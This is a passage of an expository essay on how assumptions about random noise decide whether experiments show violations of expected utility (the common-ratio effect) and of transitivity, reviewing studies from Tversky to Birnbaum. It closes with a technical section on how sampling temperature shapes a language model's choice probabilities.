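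The conjecture does much better in prediction. Expected utility with contextual noise scores −2,303, which is better than rank-dependent utility with any of the other three noise models. For forecasting choices over new sums, choosing a better noise model would have helped more than replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility.

Tests of the independence axiom itself provide more direct evidence against the conjecture. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice*, found that adding random noise to expected utility could not explain most individuals' departures from independence.

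## How the noise model decides whether the common ratio effect is a violation

Whether the common-ratio effect violates expected utility can depend on the noise model. These are the two problems from the first section:

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: $3,000 for sure | B: 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Second | C: 25% chance of $3,000 | D: 20% chance of $4,000 |

Reducing the probabilities to a quarter also divides the difference in expected utility by four:

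EU(C) − EU(D) = ¼(EU(A) − EU(B))

Anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, by Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, cites Kahneman and Tversky's original figures, in which 80 per cent of subjects chose A and 65 per cent chose D, so at least 45 per cent must have chosen both.

Experimenters usually compare how many people choose A and D, the common-ratio pattern, with how many choose B and C, its mirror image. The share with the common-ratio pattern minus the share with the mirror image always equals P(A) − P(C), where P(A) is the probability of choosing A over B and P(C) is the probability of choosing C over D. This is because people who choose both A and C add equally to both probabilities and cancel out in the difference. Comparing the patterns therefore tests whether A and C are equally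 popular. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call this the weak paired-choice test.

### One person under three noise models

Suppose $4,000 has a utility of 1 for some person and $3,000 has a utility of 0.9. A is then better than B by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and C is better than D by 0.025. If the person chooses by a logit with a noise scale of 0.1 (λ = 10), then

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/0.1)) = 73%

P(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.025/0.1)) = 56%

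The person prefers the safer option in both problems but makes more mistakes in the second, where the difference is smaller.

With a constant tremble, the size of the difference doesn't matter. If the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time, they also choose C 73 per cent of the time. Random expected utility also gives this result. If the utility of $3,000 varies between occasions, the person chooses A whenever it exceeds 0.8, and chooses C under the same condition.

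The table shows how often each pair of answers occurs if the noise is independent in the two problems.

| Noise model | A and C | B and D | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 41% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Constant tremble | 53% | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Random expected utility | 53% | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Among 100 people like this, the logit predicts about 32 with the common-ratio pattern and 15 with its mirror image, a difference that would be statistically significant in a standard test. Under a constant tremble or random expected utility, that difference would be evidence against expected utility, but expected utility with logit noise predicts it.

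Among other models of errors in comparison, contextual utility predicts the same asymmetry as the logit, because it divides each difference in utility by the range of utilities on offer, which runs from the utility of nothing to that of $4,000 in both problems. The ratio version of strict utility predicts no asymmetry, because dividing both expected utilities by four leaves their ratio unchanged. More generally, Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if choice probabilities depend only on the two expected utilities, and scaling down both gambles' chances of winning by the same factor never changes them, they must depend on the ratio of those utilities. Even then, the choice probabilities will change if the experimenter mixes both gambles with a third gamble that pays something.

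The logit can explain only a limited asymmetry. For someone who prefers C, P(C) never falls below one half, and when the probabilities are cut to a quarter of their original values, P(A) can exceed P(C) by at most about 27 percentage points, however noisy the person's choices are. The logit also predicts the opposite asymmetry among people who prefer the riskier options. If the utility of $3,000 were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the person would choose A 27 per cent of the time and C 44 per cent, and the reverse pattern would be twice as common as the common-ratio pattern. Loomes and Pogrebna note that experimenters have seldom reported this reverse pattern, though they may have picked problems that tend to produce the usual one.

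### Replacing choices with valuations

Loomes (2005) warned in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments* that the type of noise may be crucial both to interpreting such patterns and to choosing a statistical test. A significantly higher P(A) than P(C) could be evidence against expected utility only under some models of noise.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. One task finds the sure sum that a person considers as good as B. The other finds how large a prize must be for a 25 per cent chance of winning it to seem as good as D. Expected utility requires the two sums to be equal. If they were $2,700 and $3,200, the person would take a sure $3,000 over B but take D over a 25 per cent chance of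 $3,000, which is the common-ratio effect.

Noise affects valuations differently from choices. An extra dollar matters only a quarter as much when the chance of winning it is 25 per cent, so noise of a given size in utility moves the second valuation about four times as far as the first. The second valuation is therefore more variable, but not necessarily higher. Under expected utility, if the errors are symmetric and independent, it will exceed the first half the time. An experimenter can test expected utility by checking how often this happens (the sign test) or by comparing the average valuations (the mean test).

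In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference in the valuations, although individuals differed considerably. The same participants made ordinary choices, which showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in people without the preference. People whose valuations showed the preference were more likely to show the effect in their choices, so the valuations were measuring something relevant to choice.

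In an appendix to a 2022 version of the paper, McGranaghan and colleagues list only six earlier studies that used valuations in this setting, and they could obtain suitable averages from two. In one, by Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, participants on average considered an 80 per cent chance of $5.80 as good as $4 for sure. When both probabilities were divided by four, $5.27 was enough, a shift in the direction of the common-ratio effect. In the other, by Marco Castillo and David Eil, the direction of the shift depended on whether participants stated the safer payoff or the riskier one.

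### Possible biases in valuations

Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that valuations also depend on assumptions about noise. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the dollar amount. Without noise, an 80 per cent chance of $100 is worth $64 to this person, a utility of 8. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to that utility raises the average valuation to $64.25, because an upward error adds more dollars than an equal downward error removes. Dividing the probabilities by four makes the noise in the valuation four times as large and raises the average to $68. The mean test would then wrongly detect a common-ratio preference.

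McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. With ordinary risk aversion, the bias favours finding an effect, so it cannot explain why they found none. Noise could hide a real preference only if it disturbed the first valuation more than the second, and this model implies the reverse.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility if the analyst may choose both the degree of risk aversion and the size of the noise in each task. For the sign test, they construct correlated errors that make the first valuation exceed the second with any chosen probability. These proofs show that the assumptions about noise matter, but not that people's errors take these forms.

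Their example of random probability weights is less contrived. Suppose a person distorts probabilities by the formula in Bhatia and Loomes's example, exp(−(−ln p)^γ). For each valuation, γ is drawn separately and is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The person then values the quarter-sized version of an 80 per cent gamble more highly than the original 75 per cent of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe this as a bias against the common-ratio effect in most of the 2024 problems, but the inequality they prove, like this calculation, implies a bias towards it. That bias is another reason to expect a false positive from the sign test, but McGranaghan and colleagues got a null result.

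A more plausible explanation for the null result is that people approach choosing and valuing differently. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues point to many earlier discrepancies between choices and valuations, and doubt that errors in valuation are symmetric. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports that people who rank several options also reveal different preferences from people who choose between pairs. Its data suggest that the common-ratio effect may be largely an artefact of pairwise choice, although people who ranked the options still departed from expected utility in other ways. If preferences depend on how they are elicited, valuations without a common-ratio effect do not prove that the effect in choices is noise.

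### Asking whether the majority changes

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose keeping the choices but applying a stricter criterion, the strong paired-choice test. Expected utility fails this test only if the majority chooses the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. It passes if the safer option's share falls from 73 to 56 per cent, but fails if the share falls from 80 to 35 per cent, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's data.

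The test is fair to a single person under all three noise models in the example above. It is also fair under any other model in which the person chooses the option with the higher expected utility at least half the time. Blavatskyy's model of truncated errors does not meet this condition, because the errors make people overvalue small chances of large prizes. Under that model, someone who maximises expected utility could choose A most of the time in the first problem and D most of the time in the second.

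The share of experiments that count as showing a common-ratio effect depends heavily on the test used. According to Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 78 per cent of the 143 experimental designs surveyed by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann are consistent with the effect under the usual test. The survey, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reports a lower figure of 59.4 per cent, with no effect in 30.1 per cent of designs and the reverse effect in 10.5 per cent. Under the strict test, 41 per cent of designs show the effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the strict test gives 10 per cent in each direction.

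The choice of problems explains part of the gap between 41 and 10 per cent. Prospect theory predicts a change of majority only when the original options are close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied one version of the theory to 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and it predicted the common-ratio effect in only 383 (10.5 per cent). In all 383, the two options' expected values were within about 20 per cent of each other. Earlier experimenters had concentrated on such problems, while McGranaghan and colleagues deliberately used a wider range.

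But this does not explain the 10 per cent with the reverse effect. In the simulation, every combination without the common-ratio effect was consistent with expected utility, so that version of prospect theory never produced the reverse. Equal shares in both directions are closer to what small random movements around a 50 per cent split would produce.

The selection of problems also weakens the evidence from the 41 to 7 comparison. The reverse effect requires most people to choose B in the first problem, and experimenters have usually picked problems in which most people choose A. The survey figures show that the common-ratio effect is easy to produce in a familiar set of problems, but they don't show that it would be six times as common as its reverse in problems chosen at random.

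McGranaghan and colleagues commented on an earlier draft of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's critique but do not appear to have published a reply. Their follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), predates the critique, and an earlier version dates from September 2024. The 2026 version reports regularities, across a wide range of problems, that leading alternatives to expected utility cannot explain, and it proposes a new model. The 2024 null result was therefore not a general defence of expected utility.

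### Groups of people with different tastes

The strict test can also fail when an experimenter applies it to a group, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid do with the survey. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility, $4,000 has a utility of 5 for everyone, and the noise scale is again 0.1. For 60 per cent of people, $3,000 has a utility of 4.3, so A is better than B by 0.3. For the other 40 per cent, $3,000 has a utility of 3, so A is worse by 1.0.

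| Group | Share of people | P(A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 95% | 68% |
| Bold | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The majority changes from A to D although nobody violates expected utility. The cautious group makes many more errors in the second problem, while the bold group still errs rarely because its preference is so strong. The common-ratio pattern occurs in 18 per cent of cases and its mirror image in 5 per cent, so the asymmetry is also larger than in the earlier example.

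Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss a similar case from McGranaghan and colleagues. Two thirds of a group prefer A and C, always choose A, and choose between C and D at random. The rest prefer B and D and never err. A then gets two thirds of the choices and C gets one third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that these preferences could produce those figures, but they still count the figures as a violation because they take a majority choice as evidence of a preference. They argue that group data are useful only to the extent that people share some preferences. Reading majority choices this way is a reasonable convention for describing a group's typical choice, but it is an assumption about the people in the group. Their proofs that the test is unbiased do not cover mixtures like the one in the table.

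They object to a looser criterion mainly because it would detect almost nothing. They simulated 10,000 samples of 100 noisy choices from someone who follows prospect theory. A criterion that allowed for any mixture of tastes, with error rates up to one half, rejected expected utility in 3 of the samples, while the strict test rejected it in 9,727. But every simulated choice came from the same underlying preference, so the simulation doesn't show how often the strict test would wrongly reject expected utility in a group with mixed tastes.

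Intermediate criteria allow for mixed tastes but restrict the noise. If each person's logit noise is equally strong in both problems, then for every person, and therefore for any group, P(A) can exceed P(C) by at most 27 percentage points, and P(C) must be at least about 70 per cent of P(A). McGranaghan and colleagues give a weaker condition. If everyone errs at least as often in the second problem as in the first, the share choosing C must be at least half the share choosing A. The table applies these conditions to Kahneman and Tversky's result, in which 80 per cent chose A.

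| Assumption about noise | Lowest share for C under expected utility |
|---|---|
| Constant tremble or random expected utility | 80% |
| Logit, equally noisy in both problems | 56% |
| Errors at least as common in the second problem | 40% |
| Any error rate up to one half in either problem | 30% |

The actual share was 35 per cent. Expected utility can therefore explain the original result only if some people err more often in the first problem than in the second, although the smaller difference in value in the second should cause more errors there. Sampling error aside, this share is stronger evidence of a violation than the change of majority, because no mixture of tastes can explain it under the first three assumptions.

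### Testing one person at a time

Repeated choices let researchers compare each person's answers with that person's own preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 115 students in Zurich to choose between the gambles in each of 18 pairs 11 times, and timed every choice. People usually take longer when two options are close in value, so response times can help reveal which option someone prefers.

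The method counts x as preferred to y if, for every time t, the person chose x within t seconds at least as often as y. When this holds, x has the higher utility in every model that fits the data, within a broad class of models whose errors average zero. This condition identified a preference in about 89 per cent of cases. In the three sets of common-ratio problems, between 52 and 65 per cent of people preferred the riskier option when both probabilities were low, compared with 9 to 14 per cent when the safer option was certain.

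The method requires few assumptions about noise, but 11 answers do not measure a probability precisely. The person in the logit example prefers C and chooses it 56 per cent of the time, but has a 34 per cent chance of choosing D more often than C in 11 answers. If an experimenter classified a group of such people by their majority choices, 32 per cent would show the common-ratio pattern and only 3 per cent its mirror image. The response-time condition should exclude some of these chance majorities, but the experimenter must also estimate the response-time distributions from the data, so the condition may not exclude them all.

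Loomes and Pogrebna used a series of choices instead of a single pair of problems. They asked 81 people to choose between an 80 per cent chance of £40 and a sure sum, which ranged from £16 to £36 in steps of £2. They then offered the same choices with every probability divided by four. Each choice came up four times, separated by other questions. If expected utility is correct and people choose the better option at least half the time, the sum at which someone is equally likely to pick either option should be the same in both series. Errors may make the person's choices change more gradually around that sum in the second series, but they should not move it.

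It moved for most people. Loomes and Pogrebna estimated it from the total number of times each person chose the riskier option. It was more than £2 higher in the second series for 55 of the 81 people, including 39 for whom it was at least £6 higher. It fell by more than £2 for only 4 people and stayed within £2 for the other 22.

In the choices involving £30, the closest match to Kahneman and Tversky's problem, the common-ratio pattern occurred 158 times over the four rounds and its mirror image 5 times. People chose the safer option 72 per cent of the time in the first series and 25 per cent in the second. That 47-point drop is well above 27 points, the largest drop the logit allows for any mixture of tastes.

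Noise should also have produced the reverse effect at low sums, where most people preferred the gamble. At £16, people chose the gamble 79 per cent of the time in the first series. More errors should have lowered that share in the second series, but it rose to 93 per cent. At all 11 sums, the safer option's share in the second series was less than half its share in the first, which also violates the weaker condition from McGranaghan and colleagues, though only barely at £36. Individuals did not become noticeably less consistent either. They gave mixed answers to an average of 2.2 of the 11 pairs in each series, although some of the variation in the second series may have been at sums above £36, which the experiment did not test.

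These results are hard to reconcile with expected utility under any of the three main noise models, but they do not support the usual version of prospect theory either. In a separate treatment with 67 people, Loomes and Pogrebna reduced the probabilities in two steps, first to a half and then to a quarter of their original values. Standard estimates of how people distort probabilities imply that most of the switching should occur in the first step, when the safer option stops being certain. Instead, the share of choices for an 80 per cent chance of £40 over a sure £20 was 70 per cent, and the riskier option's share fell to 62 per cent at half the probabilities before rising to 80 per cent at a quarter. Across the three pairs of problems that Loomes and Pogrebna could follow through both steps, 54 people moved towards the riskier option in the second step and 2 moved away from it.

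Loomes and Pogrebna suggest an explanation from Ariel Rubinstein's 1988 model. When two probabilities look similar, as 25 and 20 per cent do, people may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. They would then violate independence because of how they compare the options, even if certainty had no special appeal.

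## How the noise model decides whether choices are intransitive

Ignoring small differences in probability can also make preferences circular. Suppose a man choosing between two gambles takes the one with the larger prize when their chances of winning look about equal, and the one with the better chance of winning when the chances clearly differ. If each gamble in a series has a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before, he prefers each gamble to the next but prefers the last to the first. His preferences are intransitive, so no utility function can represent them.

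One cycle in someone's answers is weak evidence of intransitive preferences, because a single slip can produce it. A person who tossed a coin for each of the three pairwise choices among x, y and z would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore repeat the choices and ask whether the choice probabilities could come from transitive preferences, and the answer depends on the noise model they use.

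### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Two of the conditions that researchers test apply when x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities:

Weak: P(x,z) ≥ ½

Strong: P(x,z) ≥ max{P(x,y), P(y,z)}

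The triangle inequality applies to any three options, in any order:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Every Fechner model satisfies the strong form. If x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). So u(x) − u(z) is at least as large as both u(x) − u(y) and u(y) − u(z). Since F is increasing, P(x,z) is at least as large as both P(x,y) and P(y,z). A model that adds independent noise with the same distribution to each option's utility is a Fechner model, so it also satisfies the strong form.

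The strong form also guarantees the triangle inequality. If P(x,z) is at least P(x,y), then P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) is at most P(y,z), which cannot exceed one. In the reverse direction, P(z,y) and P(y,x) are each at most one half, so their sum cannot exceed one either.

If some options are noisier than others, the strong form can fail. Let the perceived values of x, y and z follow independent normal distributions with means 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then

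P(x,y) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 1.00

P(y,z) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 10²)) ≈ 0.54

P(x,z) = Φ(2/√(0.1² + 10²)) ≈ 0.58

The strong form would require x to beat z almost every time. The weak form still holds, because with normal noise the option with the higher mean wins at least half the time.

Birnbaum (2021) gives an example in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*. Someone who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half the time. The same person always prefers Rome plus $1 to Rome, but still picks Rome plus $1 over Paris only half the time. This pattern violates strong stochastic transitivity, but few people would call it irrational.

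Random preferences guarantee only the triangle inequality. Two events with probabilities p and q happen together with probability at least p + q − 1, so the person draws an ordering with x above y and y above z with probability at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1. Every such ordering puts x above z, so P(x,z) must be at least this large.

The table shows which conditions each model always satisfies.

| Model | Weak form | Strong form | Triangle inequality |
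|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering with a constant tremble | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fechner noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent normal noise with unequal variances | Yes | No | Yes |
| One ordering with a separate error rate for each question | Yes | No | No |
| Random preferences | No | No | Yes |

### Majority cycles from transitive preferences

Suppose a woman ranks three options from best to worst as xyz, yzx or zxy, each a third of the time. She then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she follows a transitive ordering every time she chooses. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for three voters who decide by majority rule.

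*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a dissertation supervisor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so over a term she chooses place A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. An analyst who tested weak stochastic transitivity would call her preferences intransitive, but her choices satisfy the triangle inequality because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals 1, the maximum allowed.

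Choices can also satisfy the weak form but violate the triangle inequality. This happens when P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both 1 and P(x,z) is ½, which makes the left-hand side of the inequality 1.5, above its limit of 1. Someone who always ranks x above y and y above z must always rank x above z, so no mixture of orderings can produce these choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that neither condition implies the other.

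In a less extreme case, Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second supervisor, who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. Under random preferences the last figure would have to be at least 80 per cent, so they conclude that this supervisor's rationality is open to question, rather than the first's. But Birnbaum shows that someone with a single transitive ordering would produce the same three figures by erring 10 per cent of the time on the first two questions and 30 per cent on the third. The supervisor judged irrational is therefore the first if variation comes only from error and the second if it comes only from changing preferences.

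The triangle inequality is stricter overall than weak stochastic transitivity. If all three choice probabilities were drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, they would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity 75 per cent of the time, the triangle inequality 67 per cent and strong stochastic transitivity 25 per cent.

### Tversky's experiment

The best-known evidence of intransitive preferences comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24 from each gamble to the next. Participants saw the chances as shaded sections of a wheel, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose like the man in the first example, by a rule that psychologists call a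 lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky first screened 18 volunteers and kept the 8 who seemed most prone to cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs of gambles, with these 200 choices mixed among 200 between unrelated gambles. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, counting one gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it most of the time. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

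The experiment did not let people say they were indifferent. If someone were indifferent among all five gambles and tossed a coin for every choice, their majority choices would contain a cycle about 88 per cent of the time (breaking any ties at random), because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of majority choices are transitive. Repeating each choice more times would not lower this rate, since one gamble in each pair would still come out slightly ahead by chance.

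A proper statistical test has to allow for this, but the standard test Tversky used does not. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with a correct test and found that only one person's violation of the weak form was statistically significant. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, more than 600 publications cited Tversky over roughly the next two decades, but fewer than 25 cited the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but it did not include random preferences among the models it compared.

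### Testing all mixtures of orderings

Regenwetter and colleagues replaced the weak form with the random preference model. Five gambles have 120 possible orderings. Each ordering is a point in a space with one dimension for each of the ten pairs, and its coordinate for a pair is 1 or 0 depending on which gamble it ranks higher. Mixing the orderings in all possible proportions produces the linear ordering polytope, the solid whose corners are these 120 points. For up to five options, a set of choice probabilities lies in the polytope exactly when it satisfies all the triangle inequalities. Five options have 20 such inequalities, two for each of the ten sets of three. With six or more options, the probabilities must also satisfy further conditions.

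In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had choice proportions outside the polytope, but this test found only one outside by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.01). Another was borderline (p = 0.05). Tversky had selected these eight from 18 volunteers because their choices seemed intransitive, so one clear violation is weak evidence of intransitivity.

Counting violations would have been misleading. One participant broke six triangle inequalities, all by small amounts, and the test gave a p-value of 0.34. Another broke only one, but the p-value was lower, at 0.20.

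For their new experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them. The students chose among three sets of five gambles: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set in which every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and paperback books. Each student chose 20 times from each pair and made about 800 choices in a single session, including distractors. In 18 of the 54 cases (one for each student and set), the choice proportions fell outside the polytope, but only two violations were significant, both by the same student. Chance alone should produce two or three significant violations at the 5 per cent level.

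A simulation tested whether the method could detect violations, using 1,000 artificial people whose choice probabilities were drawn at random from outside the polytope. The test rejected the model for 76.6 per cent of them. That is good power against an arbitrary alternative, though many of the simulated people must have been much further from transitivity than any real person is likely to be.

Passing the test also does not show that someone has coherent preferences. A person who tosses a coin for every choice picks each option with probability one half, which puts them at the centre of the polytope. Grouping that person's answers from the 20 rounds into sets of three would give about 50 cycles in 200 sets. Three students had between 49 and 55 cycles on the gambles with equal expected values, and all three passed. They may have drawn a new ordering for every choice, as the model assumes,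 or they may have been guessing.

The choice of criterion also matters in other fields. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, argue that a 2010 study of brain activity identified intransitive people with an index not based on any model of choice. They reclassified its participants using random preferences and another established criterion.

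### Response patterns behind the proportions

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the weak form is a poor test but argued that the triangle inequality has a similar fault, because both use only the proportion of times that a person chooses each option. Imagine two people who each choose among x, y and z in 100 rounds, answering all three questions once per round:

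| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering xyz | 33 | 0 |
| Ordering zxy | 33 | 0 |
| Ordering yzx | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |

Both people choose x over y, y over z and z over x, each about 66 per cent of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the first is transitive in every round and the second in none. No surviving record shows which round each answer in Tversky's experiment came from, so nobody can check which of these two people his participants resembled.

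Regenwetter and colleagues can ignore the patterns only if answers are independent, meaning that the person draws a new ordering for every question. Under that assumption, even the first person would sometimes give cyclic answers, because the three answers in a round could come from different orderings. If all three orderings were equally likely, the cycle in the table would appear in (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of rounds. No mixture of transitive orderings can make it more common if the draws are independent. Following the same cycle in most rounds is therefore good evidence against transitive random preferences, whatever the proportions are.

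Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a round or session. With this model, analysts can instead use the choice patterns to estimate how often those preferences are intransitive.

### Whether repeated answers are independent

Birnbaum first tested independence with data from 327 people who had answered each of ten questions twice. On the first question, 71 people switched between the two gambles, whereas independent answers with the same proportions would have produced about 146 switches. People switched less often than independence predicts on all ten questions, and the true-and-error model fitted all ten. However, this result reveals little about any one person's preferences, because pooling answers from people with different tastes makes the answers look dependent even if each person draws a new ordering for every choice.

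Birnbaum ran a more relevant test within individuals, using the new data of Regenwetter and colleagues on Tversky's gambles. He compared each student's 20 rounds of answers with one another. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together in time were more alike than rounds far apart, which suggests their preferences drifted during the session.

*A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) made this comparison more formal. Birnbaum used a computer to repeatedly shuffle the order of each student's 20 answers to each question, which should make no difference if the answers are independent and the choice probabilities constant. He then checked whether the differences between rounds in the real data were unusually variable, or unusually closely related to time, compared with the shuffled data. Eight of the 18 students failed at least one test. The clearest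 case was Student 2, whose answers agreed with one ranking of the five gambles only 19 times out of 40 in the first four rounds, but 145 times out of 160 in the remaining 16.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the original analysis with a different test. It counts how often a person's answer to a question changes from one presentation to the next and compares this count with the number expected if the answers were independent. The test rejected independence in only 17 of 540 cases, or about 3 per cent. They also objected that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests were unknown, and noted that no student failed either of them in all three sets of gambles.

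Their own figures weaken this defence. When they simulated independent answers, Birnbaum's tests had false-alarm rates of 4.2 to 6.4 per cent at the 5 per cent level, so about one of the 18 students should fail each test by chance. Between four and six failed each test in each set of gambles. Student 2 passed all 30 of the alternative tests despite an obvious shift in preferences. A test of one question at a time, with only 20 answers, easily misses a gradual change.

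Cha and colleagues argued more convincingly that if someone's choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality at every moment, their averages satisfy it too, however much the probabilities drift. Independence matters for calculating the p-values, but drift alone cannot move a person with transitive random preferences outside the polytope. They also repeated the analysis without the first four rounds, in case students had been warming up. The results barely changed, except that one more student, Student 4, now failed significantly on Tversky's gambles. These points don't address Birnbaum's main concern that someone with intransitive preferences may pass.

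### People who choose in cycles

Student 4 failed in the way Tversky predicted. Birnbaum had already noticed that in three pairs of neighbouring gambles, this student chose the larger prize 80, 85 and 90 per cent of the time, but between the two gambles at the ends of that chain, the student chose the better chance of winning 80 per cent of the time. An ordering can agree with at most three of these four majority choices, so under random preferences the four percentages could add up to at most 300, but they add up to 335. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds (60 per cent), whereas independent draws from transitive orderings would produce it at most 32 per cent of the time. Birnbaum was cautious because one striking pattern among 18 students and several possible subsets of gambles could be a coincidence.

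Even if such cycles are real, Tversky's explanation that people compare gambles one feature at a time is probably wrong. People who did this would ignore a probability that both gambles share. Birnbaum reports an experiment in which one gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25 and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25, with the same chance of the higher sum in both. An estimated 95 per cent of people preferred the first gamble when that chance was 5 per cent, but only 7 per cent did when it was 95 per cent. Birnbaum suggests instead that two nearly equal wheels may look identical to people. In the same research, only about 1 per cent of people seemed to be truly intransitive on a set of three gambles like Tversky's.

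Different gambles produce more cycles. In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna published an experiment with gambles like these, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27 | 5 | 5 |

If the same marble decides all three gambles, X pays more than Y on two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Someone who picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

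In the 2021 study, Birnbaum gave four such sets of gambles to 24 students and excluded two who answered almost at random. Each student answered every question twice in each of 30 short sessions, for a total of 60 answers per question. Most of the remaining 22 were transitive, but 7 showed statistically significant intransitive preferences at least part of the time. One student followed the rule's predicted cycle in an estimated 95 per cent of cases. Another followed it almost perfectly on two of the four sets and was transitive on the other two.

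Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality on their overall choice proportions. One of them was mostly transitive at first, but in each of the last eight sessions gave the same cycle both times on all four sets of gambles. Independent draws from transitive orderings would practically never produce 64 cycles in a row. The overall proportions hid these cycles by averaging them with the earlier transitive answers.

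The true-and-error model fitted this student's answers poorly, but the conclusion about the student does not depend on the model's details. The estimates for people with occasional cycles are less certain, because the students completed thirty sessions within two hours and may have remembered and repeated their answers.

Ranyard and Taylor defend Tversky more directly in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They reviewed six replications of the lottery task and fitted a model in which people compare gambles feature by feature and add up the differences. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them violated the weak form in the way it predicted. However, random preferences can also violate the weak form, so the model's good fit does not rule them out.

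Researchers still disagree about how common intransitive preferences are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that human choice has proved transitive under appropriate stochastic models. But when they tested language models, they found that pooling choices from different conditions can create an apparently transitive ranking that matches none of the separate conditions. Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter's group that the evidence of intransitivity in Tversky's gambles is weak. Butler and Pogrebna's gambles are harder to reconcile with the view that people are generally transitive, because a simple and sensible-looking rule produces a cycle, and a few people appear to follow that rule consistently.

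## What temperature does to a language model's choice probabilities

Language models also give different answers to repeated questions, but the main source of their randomness is known, and experimenters can often adjust it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a text, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random with those probabilities. For a longer answer, the software adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

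If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (the sum of e^(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j)

The number τ is the temperature. Lowering it exaggerates the differences between logits, and raising it shrinks them. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a prompt describes two options, labels them A and B, and asks for a single letter. Leaving other tokens aside, the chance of A is

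P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

This is the logit model from the section on Fechner noise, with 1/τ as the precision λ. If A's logit is higher by 1, the temperature has these effects:

| Temperature | Chance of A | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 62% | 47% |

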